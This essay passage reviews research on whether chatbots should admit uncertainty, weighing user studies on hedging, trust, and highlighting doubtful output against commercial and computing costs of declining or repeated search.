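Companies may have a commercial reason to keep their chatbots from declining questions. Wei Xing, a researcher at the University of Sheffield, argued in *The Conversation* in September 2025 that users would quickly abandon ChatGPT if it declined even 30% of their questions. Xing cited an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings than with displays that presented readings as certain, even when those readings were wrong. Xing also expected confidence estimates to make each reply much more expensive.

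Kim's experiment gives some support to this objection. First-person hedges lowered people's desire to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on the five-point scale, even though they helped people answer correctly. One participant called the system "very non-committal in its answers". But impersonal hedges did not lower the desire to use it, and neither kind clearly changed how capable or honest people thought the system was. The system hedged half its replies at random, so the hedges were little help in judging which replies to trust, and participants did not find out during the task which replies had been wrong.

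People who do discover the mistakes may react differently. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues had people bet repeatedly on whether an AI system's answers were right. After only a few answers with misleading confidence, people trusted the system less, and their trust recovered very slowly. A chatbot that sounds surer than it should might therefore please people at first and lose them later. The best test of whether they leave would be to follow customers of a real product over months, which none of these studies did.

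How often a chatbot would have to decline also matters. Claude Fable 5.2 declined or only partly answered about 9% of the questions on AA-Omniscience, a test designed to be difficult. The share is probably lower for everyday requests, many of which ask for help with writing or programming rather than obscure facts. Google released its Gemini 4 models even though they decline much more readily when they do not know.

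A chatbot can often answer a question and mark the doubtful part instead of just saying "I don't know". A reply about a little-known politician might give the person's party and constituency plainly but add that the year of birth needs checking. There is some evidence that people like this approach. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2023) tested it with 30 programmers using a program that generated code. Participants finished faster when the program highlighted the parts of the code that a programmer was most likely to need to change, and they preferred this to having no highlights. Highlighting the tokens to which the model had given a low probability did not help. Users may therefore welcome signs of doubt only when these point to something they need to fix.

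In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Sofia Eleni Spatharioti and colleagues had people use a chatbot to compare cars. Highlighting possibly incorrect information in colour made people much more likely to notice errors and improved their decisions.

Instead of declining to answer, a system can also search for the missing information. *Meet the researcher fighting AI hallucinations at Google Cloud* (Morange, 2026) describes a Google system for businesses that want answers from their own records. An ordinary system searches once and may guess whatever it fails to find. Google's system divides the request into parts, searches the relevant database for each one, and searches again if the results are insufficient. The article is promotional and gives no error rates. When no database contains the answer, searching cannot help, and the system still needs to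 be able to say so.

Repeated searches also use more computing power, so Xing's point about cost applies here. Asking a model to state its confidence, however, adds very little computation. A company could do that for most questions and take repeated samples only when a mistake would be expensive.

For many professional users, an AI that admits doubt would be worth the extra cost. Kim and colleagues mention the lawyer who submitted court opinions invented by ChatGPT in 2023. The court fined the lawyers involved $5,000, far more than it would have cost to look up the cases after an "I don't know". Xing accepts that the extra computation is worth paying for in work such as medical diagnosis, where errors have serious consequences. Google offers businesses a preview of its search system, so it evidently expects them to want more reliable answers, but the preview does not yet show how much they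 will pay.
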